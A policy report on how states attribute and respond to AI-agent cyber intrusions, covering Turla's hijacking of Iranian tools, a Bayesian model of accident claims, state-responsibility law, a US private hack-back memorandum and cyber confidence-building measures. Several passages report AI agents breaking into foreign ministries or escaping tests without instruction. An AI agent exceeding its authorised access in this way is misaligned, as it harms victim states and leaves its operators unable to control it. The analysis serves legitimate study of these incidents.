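### Borrowed evidence: Turla

The Turla group, which many reports link to Russia, went further and used real Iranian tools and servers. Checking the files for inconsistencies would not have exposed this, because the tools really were Iranian.

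The security company Symantec reported one instance in June 2019. In October, a joint advisory from the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NSA and NCSC, 2019) revealed a much wider operation. The NCSC had earlier warned about Neuron and Nautilus, two of the tools Turla was using. Further analysis showed that both tools were very likely Iranian.

The first clue came from comparing victims, many of them in the Middle East. On some machines, a server associated with Iranian hackers had installed the tool, and a server associated with Turla had connected to it later. That connection required the right cryptographic keys.

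A log file recovered from another victim made it unlikely that the two groups were working together. It showed Turla scanning more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, and marking possible finds "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". Turla evidently understood the Iranian tools but did not know everywhere the Iranians had installed them, which a partner could have found out by asking. The agencies concluded that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware" of what Turla was doing. Turla had broken into the Iranians' own systems and copied lists of victims, passwords and records of what their operators typed.

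CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) named the Iranian group as APT34, citing Symantec. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* described Turla's use of the group's infrastructure as probably the first publicly known case of one state's hackers hijacking another's to reach more victims.

NSA and NCSC described the takeover as a way to gather intelligence, and did not accuse Turla of trying to frame Iran. Still, a victim that had traced only the first server would have blamed Iran based on genuine evidence. This supports a caution in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, as quoted in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an operation's origin in a government's own infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence"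 for blaming that government.

A hijacked AI agent would create the same problem, because the provider's records would correctly identify an innocent company's account. The agencies exposed Turla because they could compare many victims over a long period. A government with only a few days to study a single intrusion would have much less evidence.

### How much is a proof worth?

Suppose a state claims that an intrusion was an accident and offers some proof. Its value depends on how easily a liar could have offered the same thing. Let q be the share of accident claims that are true, a the chance that an honest claimant can produce the proof, and b the chance that a liar can. Once the state has produced it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true:

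qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose that q is 0.3 and a is 0.9. If b is also 0.9, the proof leaves the probability at 0.3. This is probably true of a signed statement from a minister or a log that the accused state could have written itself. If b is only 0.1, the probability rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

The next table also shows what the victim should believe if the state fails to produce the proof. The numbers are illustrative, and q is 0.3 throughout.

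| Chance an honest claimant can produce it (a) | Chance a liar can (b) | Probability of an accident with the proof | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

In the last row, half of honest claimants also fail to provide proof, perhaps because the company has deleted its logs or the records contain military secrets. Failure to provide proof is then weaker evidence that a state is lying. A victim that demands proof should therefore consider whether an innocent state could provide it.

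If every false claim is made to hide a deliberate attack by the claimant, a worthless proof leaves a 0.7 probability of an attack. Under the previous section's rule for retaliation, that justifies retaliating at once when a wrongful strike and a delay would be equally harmful, since the threshold is then 0.5. The proof with a b of 0.1 reduces the probability to 0.21, below the lowest threshold in that section's table, 0.33.

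The value of q can also change. Suppose three out of ten claims are true, and the seven false ones work so well that liars make 14 the next year. If there are still only three true claims, even the proof with a b of 0.1 gives a probability of only 0.66 that a claim is true. Honest states then need better proof to be believed.

### Kang Lee's argument

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. He is mainly concerned with agents that a state can disown. Anthropic and OpenAI report criminal misuse of their models, but the companies behind Chinese models do not, so hackers who switch to Chinese models escape notice.

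One of his examples comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which observed Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they handed reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. Another is an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Up to eight agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not identify which model the agents used.

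Lee does not think the weak response began with AI. Taiwan's National Security Bureau logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. People he met in Taiwan mentioned the 2024 figure without much alarm. According to a later summary by The Insider, which published his column, Lee's explanation is that the attacks go unpunished because they amount to espionage and do not disable infrastructure.

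His point about detection is well supported. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) says that Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform. Dakota Cary, a specialist on Chinese hacking quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, describes China's open models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight". Exposure may also harm attackers less than it used to. A Lawfare column on a group called SilkParasite predicts that the group will recover quickly from the publication of its malware, because AI has sped up its development work.

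But agents also create evidence, because they keep detailed records and sometimes handle them carelessly. Dream learned about the Taiwan operation from an online archive of 1,395 files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the operators' messages were in Simplified Chinese, so Dream thought a link to China was highly probable. Dream still declined to name a country, which seems sensible because language is easy to fake.

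In another case, a Chinese hacker's own agent misconfigured a file server and exposed his entire infrastructure. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks could read his session logs and see which models he used, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). Neither investigation needed help from the company that made the model. However, more careful operators would not appear in such reports, so these cases do not show how often agents expose the people running them.

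Lee's argument is weaker on punishment. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a Chinese contractor group whose employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army. The group had operated since 2018, and its hacking platforms were built before anyone delegated such work to AI agents. After the Artex breaches, Donald Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us", according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. If a president reacts that way when his own officials already suspect China, a lack of evidence is not the main obstacle to punishment.

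### What gives a false accident away

China or any other state would gain some extra protection by calling an operation an accident, but less than it seems, because an operation's purpose is often clear from its targets. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how Vapor Panda used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries on several continents and American defence and semiconductor companies. The security company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator instructed the agents in Chinese.

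In an attack on one Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. An agent that had entered the body's systems by accident while doing research would have no reason to have four-year-old keys.

The model can include this kind of evidence. Suppose that one in ten genuine accidents reaches a target of intelligence value, compared with eight in ten disguised operations. If the victim is such a target, the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.3 to about 0.05. Even the strong proof, with an a of 0.9 and a b of 0.1, then raises it to only about 0.33. An attacker who understands this can add some worthless targets as cover, but that takes time and increases the risk of discovery.

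Repeated claims of accident also become less credible, but slowly, because genuine accidents repeat too, as OpenAI's did in 2026. A second accident from the same country is therefore weak evidence of a lie, but a third in a row that hits a foreign ministry is much stronger evidence. On the figures above, three genuine accidents would all hit such targets one time in a thousand, while three disguised operations would do so about half the time. This assumes that the incidents are independent, which they would not be if one company kept running the same agent on the same foreign-policy task.

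A victim can also demand, without settling the question of intent, that the source state shut down the agent, close the access it used, delete what it took and pay for the damage. An honest government should want the agent stopped anyway, so a refusal would suggest that the attack was deliberate. These demands make a false claim of accident less useful after sabotage, because the attacker has to end the disruption and pay for it. They work less well against spying, because an intelligence service can read the stolen files before agreeing to delete them.

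### What the excuse costs

To claim an accident, a state has to admit that the agent came from its own territory, which victims often struggle to prove. After Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for GTG-1002, China's embassy in Washington said that tracing cyberattacks was complex and accused the United States of using the issue to "smear and slander" China. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing generally denies such allegations. A state that can still deny everything has little reason to make that admission, so claiming an accident is most useful once the technical evidence is overwhelming.

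Once a state claims that its attack was an accident, the victim will ask for the agent's instructions and logs. The state must then forge them, which is risky, or refuse, which looks bad. Other victims can search their own networks for traces of the same agent. The officials and company staff who know the truth have to keep to the story, and a foreign intelligence service may intercept them discussing what really happened. If the lie comes out, other governments will be less likely to believe the state when one of its companies has a real accident, perhaps during a crisis when it badly needs their trust.

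Disguising ordinary spying as an accident is probably not worth the trouble, since governments already tolerate a good deal of spying. But a state caught disabling a power grid or a military network could face sanctions or force, so it has much more to gain from calling the attack an accident. It would gain most in a crisis, when the victim has the least time to check.

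## What does international law ask of the source state and the victim?

Even if an intrusion was an accident, someone may still owe the victim a remedy. Suppose a private company in state A is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a ministry's computers in state B without being told to, much as in the Medicare breach. Lawyers would first ask whether the break-in was an act of state A. If it was not, A may still have failed in a duty, such as a duty to make the company stop. B's permitted response depends on both points.

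The usual starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them. Under article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers use "attribution" more narrowly than investigators do, to mean treating somebody's conduct as the state's own.

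### Is the break-in an act of state A?

An AI agent is not a legal person. The International Law Commission notes that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", so whether an agent's conduct is attributable to a state depends on who ran the agent and in what capacity.

If a government body ran the agent, the break-in is almost certainly A's act. Ministries, armies and government laboratories are organs of the state under article 4, and article 7 makes the state responsible for what they do in that capacity, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their official status. The Spanish government had justified such a rule in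 1898 by saying that nobody could usually prove whether an official had acted on orders. AI agents raise the same problem. No court has applied article 7 to one, but if a test agent run by the UK AI Security Institute broke into a foreign ministry, Britain would struggle to disown the act by saying that nobody had ordered it.

Article 5 covers private companies that exercise public powers under the state's own law. The Commission's example is a railway company with its own police. An arrest by the railway police is an act of the state, but selling tickets is not. A company testing its own product is likewise not exercising public powers, so the test is not an act of the state under Article 5.

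Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for all the rebels' abuses. Heavy subsidies and even general control over the force were not enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In Tadić (1999), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". The Commission points out that the tribunal was judging individual criminal guilt rather than state responsibility, and the Court kept its stricter test in 2007.

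Under the stricter test, A would not be responsible for the company's accident just because it funded or licensed the company or inspected its laboratory. Even owning the company would not make A responsible unless A used its ownership to bring about the break-in. This is sensible because it lets a government supervise AI testing closely without being responsible for everything that goes wrong.

Finally, under article 11 a state can adopt private conduct as its own afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure became an act of Iran only when Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A would be in a similar position if it learned that the company's agent still had access to B's ministry and ordered the company to keep that access open. Acknowledging that the break-in happened does not count as adoption,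 so A can warn B without accepting responsibility.

| Who ran the agent | Is the break-in A's act? | Does it help A that nobody ordered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| A government body | Yes | No |
| A company using public powers that A's law gives it | Yes | No |
| A company doing a job on A's instructions | Yes, if the break-in was incidental to the job | Yes, if the agent clearly went beyond the job |
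| A company under A's effective control during the operation | Yes | No |
| A company acting for itself | No, unless A adopts the break-in | A does not need the excuse |

### Does lack of intent excuse a breach?

B must also show that the break-in breached an obligation that A owed it. Some rules, such as the ban on genocide, require intent. Where a rule does not, the Commission says that "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention".

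B would most likely invoke the rule that other states must respect its sovereignty, but states disagree about what that rule forbids in cyberspace. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said he could not find a specific rule on sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. Intervention involves coercion, which is hard to do by accident. On the British view, a stray government AI agent that only read some files would probably not have violated international law.

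The African Union took almost the opposite position in 2024. It holds that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission. Under this view, the agent would have violated B's sovereignty as soon as it got in, regardless of anyone's intent.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 falls between these positions. Its experts agreed that a state violates sovereignty if its cyber operation causes physical damage on another state's territory or interferes with inherently governmental functions, but they disagreed about operations with lesser effects. An agent that stopped a ministry from paying benefits would meet the agreed threshold, but one that copied health statistics might not. For states that accept a rule on sovereignty, the better view seems to be that a state can break it by accident.

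A could also plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to comply. The standard example is a storm or loss of control that carries a state aircraft into foreign airspace, and A might compare its agent to that aircraft. But the plea fails if the state knowingly took the risk, and after the incidents of 2026 a government could hardly call an agent's escape from a test unforeseeable.

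### What A owes when a company acted alone

If the company acted for itself, A may still have broken a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop harm from its territory. The classic case is Corfu Channel, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania "knew, or must have known" of them, as the Commission puts it, and did nothing to warn other states.

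The Court did not infer that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled its territory. But that control made direct proof hard for Britain to obtain, so the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so it could hardly have missed someone laying mines there.

This reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents. A government does not watch every AI test on its territory, and the company may not know what happened either. For weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI did not know what had happened. The Tallinn experts accepted that a state can be responsible if it should have known of an operation, but they rejected a general duty to monitor networks or prevent every misuse. In the example, A's duty would probably begin only when the company or B told it about the break-in. This creates a bad incentive, because a government that requires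 companies to report accidents will acquire duties sooner than one that does not.

The duty is also fairly narrow. The Tallinn Manual applies it only to operations that have serious adverse consequences for B and would have violated B's rights if A had carried them out. A must then take feasible steps to end the operation, such as ordering the company to shut down the agent. If the agent left weeks ago, there may be nothing to end, but A would arguably still have to warn B of a continuing danger, such as a hidden way back into the ministry, just as Albania should have warned ships about the mines.

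No general rule of international law makes the source state pay for a private company's accident once it is over. States have agreed on stricter rules in treaties on other risky technologies, but no comparable treaty covers AI agents. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, a launching state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if the launch was private and nobody was at fault.

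States also dispute whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say it does. Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States have doubted that enough state practice exists to support a binding rule. The American position matters most here, because American companies developed the agents in all the uninstructed breaches disclosed in 2026.

### The UN norms

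Eleven norms that UN member states have endorsed partly fill this gap. A group of government experts drew them up in 2015, and another group explained in 2021 how states should apply them. The norms are voluntary, so A would not break the law merely by ignoring one.

Under one norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. According to the 2021 report, a state that learns of such activity, or receives a notice in good faith, should take reasonable steps to end it. The state need not monitor everything on its territory. It should acknowledge the notice, which does not imply agreeing with it, and help establish what happened. B can send a notice through the UN's directory of national contact points.

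Under another norm, states should answer appropriate requests for help when malicious cyber acts hit another state's critical infrastructure. They should also answer requests to curb malicious activity from their own territory.

The wording fits accidents poorly. An unintended break-in is not obviously malicious, and a private company acting alone cannot commit an internationally wrongful act, since only a state can. State A could use either point to refuse help without contradicting the text. That would be a strange argument, though, because State B usually cannot know whether the break-in was an accident until State A helps.

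The norms also apply to B, which should consider all the relevant information before it blames another state. This includes the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The 2021 report adds the results of consultations between the states concerned. B should therefore ask A for an explanation and take the answer into account, even if it suspects the answer is false.

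### Countermeasures and mistakes

B can always respond in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, such as limiting diplomatic contacts or withdrawing voluntary aid. Lawyers call this retorsion, and the International Law Commission's draft commentary (2001) distinguishes it from countermeasures. A countermeasure would normally be unlawful, but a state may take one in response to another state's unlawful act, provided it does not use force. For example, B might freeze A's assets in breach of a treaty. In a 1970s aviation dispute, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which a tribunal accepted as proportionate.

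The American response was lawful because France had in fact broken the agreement. The International Law Commission says that a state which relies on its own assessment of the facts acts "at its own risk". If B freezes A's assets and A turns out to have done nothing unlawful, B has itself committed a wrongful act, however confident it was. A may then demand reparation and, if B refuses, take countermeasures of its own.

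State B could mistake an accident for an attack by state A and still be entitled to take countermeasures. This could be the case if a government laboratory in A ran the agent and the break-in violated B's sovereignty, because the break-in would be A's act even though nobody ordered it. B's mistake would matter much more if a private company had run the agent, because A might then have broken no obligation.

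B may use countermeasures only to make A stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. They must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats. The Commission's draft commentary explains that diplomats would otherwise become "resident hostages", and that states most need diplomatic channels when relations are strained.

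Countermeasures also have to target the responsible state. Suppose the agent attacked through a rented server in a third country, C. B may violate C's rights by breaking into that server, even if A ordered the operation.

Under Article 52, before B takes countermeasures, it must call on A to stop the unlawful act and make reparation, announce its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. If B urgently needs to preserve its rights, for example by freezing money that A could move within minutes, it may skip the announcement and the offer, but not the initial demand. Britain does not accept that a state must always give notice when it responds to a covert cyber intrusion, since a warning could reveal what the victim knows or how it will respond.

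B must suspend its countermeasures if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, unless A fails to take part in good faith. But B does not lose its rights just because the agent has left, since A may still owe reparation.

### When the cause is unknown

Before B knows the cause, it can protest, ask A for information or demand that A stop the activity. Such a demand also gives A the knowledge that due diligence requires. If A then does nothing while serious harm continues, B can complain about that failure without proving who ordered the break-in. B can do this only if due diligence legally binds A, and any countermeasure would have to be proportionate to A's failure to act.

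In an emergency B may have to go further. If the agent is disabling hospitals and B can stop it only by breaking into a server abroad and shutting it down, B could plead necessity under article 25, which does not depend on anyone else's wrongdoing. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker aground outside British waters, to burn the oil threatening the English coast. Other attempts to deal with the oil had failed, and no state protested.

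The plea succeeds only if B faces a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and its action is the only way to protect that interest. If B could disconnect the hospitals instead, the plea would fail, even if that were more expensive or less convenient. B's action must also not seriously impair an essential interest of another state, so B could not shut down a server that also ran A's ambulance service. B also loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, perhaps by ignoring a warning about the flaw the agent used.

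The Commission accepts that a state pleading necessity may be uncertain about the future, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. B therefore has to know a good deal about what the agent is about to do, but not who sent it. Even then, B could not use the plea to justify military force.

### Companies that work for the state

All this gives A a strong reason to say the company acted alone. Two American developments in 2026 made that claim harder to believe.

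The first was the growing military use of commercial models. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that opened the way for their models to be used on classified systems. The article also cites reporting in June that suggested Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

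Selling a model to a government does not turn the company's own tests into acts of the state. But the victim may find it hard to tell from the evidence whether an incident came from a company's test or a state operation. After Anthropic's faulty tests with Mythos 5, a foreign ministry that found a Mythos model in its network would have to consider both another testing accident and an NSA operation.

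The second development affects the law as well as the evidence. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum issued in August, lets vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their computer systems. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments run the programme and must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says the memorandum lacks details that its success will depend on. Just Security points out that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents.

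An operation approved under the programme would be an act of the United States. The companies work "under the control and oversight of the Federal Government", which is close to the wording of article 8. The memorandum links that control to compliance with the main American anti-hacking law, which exempts authorised law enforcement. This wording protects companies from prosecution in the United States, but it would also help a foreign state prove American responsibility.

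Article 5 may apply too, since pursuing criminals is a police function. If so, the United States would remain responsible under article 7 even if a company's AI agent strayed from a criminal's server into a foreign ministry's. If only article 8 applied, American lawyers could argue that the agent had clearly gone beyond its job. That argument would be awkward after the government had promised "complete oversight and control" of the companies' work.

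The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) identifies the targets as groups in foreign jurisdictions, so many operations will probably reach computers on another state's territory. The public text of the memorandum does not mention asking that state for permission, although it requires a review of operations that raise issues under international law. Officials are to assume that a group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that this definition is broad enough to include criminal groups with state support. A company could therefore attack a group that was under another government's effective control at the time. The United States could not use its assumption as a defence, because under article 3 a state cannot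 use its own law to excuse an international wrong.

A company that discovers it has exceeded its approved limits must stop and notify the programme's coordination centre, which informs the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples concern American people and systems. The public text does not require anyone to tell a foreign government that an operation hit one of its ministries by mistake, although the programme's procedures or a classified annex may require this.

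The programme also affects companies that acted alone. Before August 2026, a ministry that traced a break-in to an American security company could reasonably suppose that the company had made a mistake or broken American law. Now the company might be working for the government. The memorandum does not require officials to publish the names of participating companies, and those companies may continue other lawful defensive work. Like the railway that both makes arrests and sells tickets, one company could therefore act for the state and for itself on the same day.

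Since every operation needs written approval, American officials could at least search their files for an approval that covered the break-in. If they found none, they would still have to persuade the ministry that their secret files contained no such approval.

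## Which confidence-building measures already exist, and have they worked?

A government that finds an intruder in its network can ask another government for an explanation, and UN norms encourage it to do so. But someone in the other government has to answer, know what happened and be allowed to say so. Confidence-building measures are meant to arrange this in advance. They began as Cold War military practices. Most do one of four things.

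Contact measures give each government an office to call. Under transparency measures, a state publishes information, such as its cyber strategy, so that others know what it normally does and who is in charge of it. Under notice measures, a state announces an event such as a missile test beforehand, or reports an accident just after it happens. Restraint measures rule out certain acts, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. The cyber measures that states have agreed since 2013 mostly provide contact and transparency, and the main ones do not oblige a state to report an accident to the affected government.

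### Sixteen measures in Europe

The 57 member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) include both rivals and allies, among them the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They adopted eleven cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. All sixteen are voluntary, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) listed their voluntary nature among the main elements of Russia's approach.

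The third measure comes closest to what a state would need after an AI agent's break-in. Under it, states will "on a voluntary basis and at the appropriate level hold consultations" to reduce the risk of misperception (OSCE, 2016). A later measure on protected communication channels commits states to rather little. They will conduct activities for officials and experts "to support the facilitation" of such channels (Digital Watch, *OSCE confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of conflict*), so a state could meet the commitment by holding a seminar.

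In a 2023 booklet, the OSCE reported that 56 of its 57 members had named at least one contact point under measure 8, and that 98 per cent of members were implementing the measures. The 98 per cent includes any state that has carried out at least one of the sixteen measures, even if it has only named a contact point.

The OSCE also checks whether the contacts respond. In some communication checks they answer a simple question, while in others contact points from several countries work through a scenario together, which is much closer to a real incident. Contact points also meet every year in Vienna, but attendance has dropped from 86 contact points from 51 states at the fourth meeting to 63 representatives from 41 states at the sixth, in June 2026, according to OSCE counts. Travel budgets may explain the drop as well as a loss of interest would.

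These measures did not stop Russia from attacking Ukrainian networks, and nobody should have expected them to. The 2017 NotPetya attack is a fairer test, because much of the damage outside Ukraine was probably unintended. Russia could have used its network of named contacts to warn other members that the malware was spreading, but it denied responsibility and is not known to have warned anyone. Contact points are little use for reporting an accident when the report would mean admitting to an attack.

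Helene Pleil compared six organisations' cyber measures in interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* and concluded that "formulation is easier than implementation". Negotiators looked for wording that every state could accept and left the practical details for later. She also notes that nominations of contact points are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out what states have done about the other measures. That may make the contact networks look more successful than the rest. Pleil thinks regular dialogue also builds trust, so she would not judge the measures by such outputs alone.

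### The UN directory

The United Nations moved more slowly. In 2013 a UN expert group suggested national contact points for cyber crises, but the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory did not open until 9 May 2024. By then 92 states had nominated a contact (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By October 2025 the number was over 120 (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025), or a little more than three-fifths of UN members.

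The directory is the first of eight voluntary measures that a UN working group agreed on between 2023 and 2024. The others encourage dialogue, joint exercises, training, cooperation with companies, and the sharing of national strategies and advice on protecting critical infrastructure. Some states also wanted to disclose their cyber capabilities, but they found little support. A proposal to make the reporting of software flaws a separate measure also failed, although the OSCE already had such a measure.

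To test the directory, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs emails the contacts and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It sent the first of these "pings" in June 2024. According to Digital Watch, the office reported that another in December 2024 went well, when the directory held nearly 300 individual contacts from 116 countries. A ping shows that an address works and that somebody reads the mail, but not that the reader can find out what a company's agent did or that their government will let them say so. Even the assurance a ping gives was missing for the mailbox that received OpenAI's notice to Australia. The contacts had to do more in a simulation exercise in March 2025.

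States have not agreed on what a message should contain. The UN office circulated an example template in March 2025, but Dominioni describes agreement on a standard one as an open question. States would not be required to use a standard template even if they agreed on one.

The working group was also cautious about proposals for dedicated private-sector contact points, and Dominioni cites China and the United States as examples. Governments have understandable reasons to keep companies out of diplomacy. After an AI incident, however, the company usually has the records, so an official who receives a question through the directory will have to pass it to the company and wait for an answer.

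The working group finished in July 2025, and a permanent body, the UN Global Mechanism, took over. It replaced six temporary expert groups and two temporary working groups, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The Mechanism held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the first meetings of the Mechanism's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December, so by late 2026 the Mechanism had produced speeches and plans but no new measures.

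Much of the July debate on confidence-building was about how states use the directory. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, Tonga asked on behalf of the Pacific island states for "proportionate" use that respects small governments' limits. South Korea warned against misuse, and the European Union wanted to reserve the directory for cases where states have no other contact. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Australia said nobody should use it to overwhelm national contact points. None of these speakers named an offender, but they raised the complaint often enough to suggest that some governments have received, or expect, more requests than they can answer.

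Argentina said that the UN directory's success would depend on states becoming confident enough to use it when circumstances require, and not only on periodic pings. Vanuatu, which has only a handful of officials to answer several such networks, asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. AI incidents could raise the same practical problem. Reports of the same break-in could reach a foreign government through the UN directory, a police network, a technical response team or an embassy, and each office could give a different answer.

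The Mechanism is unlikely to make any of this compulsory soon. According to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), Russia pressed at the July session for legally binding agreements, an improved directory and cyber exercises under the UN. The United States said at the same session that it would not support language suggesting that new binding obligations were needed.

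Other regional organisations have smaller sets of measures. In the Organization of American States (OAS), members name contact points and their technical teams exchange warnings. Uruguay has kept its OAS contacts up to date since 2018. The ASEAN Regional Forum, whose participants include the United States, China, Russia and North Korea, has a contact directory and workshops. GFCE's *Overview Of Existing Confidence Building Measures As Applied To Cyberspace* (2020) compares both sets with the OSCE's and shows that they rely on the same basic idea.

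The best example in the July debate of confidence-building measures being used came from Tonga. After an attack on its health system in 2025, Tonga quickly got help from partners it already knew. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later publicly blamed the attackers together. But the three governments were on friendly terms, and a state that suspects its neighbour of an attack is in a much harder position.

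### Washington and Moscow

Rivals have more often relied on direct communication lines. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and used it dozens of times during the Cold War. It carried written messages rather than voice calls, which gave both sides time to read and think.

In June 2013 presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents. The two countries' technical response teams would exchange information about malicious software. A telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Either government could also send urgent questions about an incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that had exchanged arms-control notices since 1988. The centres were a sensible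 choice because their staff were already on duty day and night and knew how to message each other.

The arrangement weakened in 2014, when the United States suspended a related working group after Russia annexed Crimea. But the channel through the centres stayed open, and on 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering. The American press reported that Moscow acknowledged the message the next day and replied only after the election, with a denial.

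The channel worked technically, since the message arrived and the other side confirmed receipt. But it could not settle a dispute about a deliberate operation that one side denied. The 2016 exchange is weaker evidence of how the channel would work after an accident, because a government with a real accident to explain would have had more reason to answer.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and that neither would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for stalled requests. The ministers had met three times by the end of 2016, and a successor dialogue met once in 2017. Neither government is publicly known to have used the hotline in a crisis.

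The promise about trade secrets is one of the few limits on cyber operations that rivals have agreed to, and its effect is hard to judge. American security researchers saw intrusions by Chinese groups fall sharply around the time of the agreement, but the decline had begun before it, in 2014. American indictments and Chinese military reforms may also have contributed.

The military and presidential lines have a longer record, which Freeman and McFarland describe in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). The two governments announced a presidential phone link in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, and have since added video calls and a working group on crisis communications. According to Freeman and McFarland, Beijing negotiates such links fairly readily after a crisis but rarely uses them in the next one.

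American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts during crises. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. During Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither the American defence secretary nor America's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart.

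The balloon incident of February 2023 is the most relevant to AI agents, because the source state said it was an accident. A Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian research craft that had blown off course, but Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to call China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who refused the call. China's defence ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Americans had understood the hotline to be for just this kind of case. The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building* reported that the Pentagon's calls in a crisis often rang unanswered.

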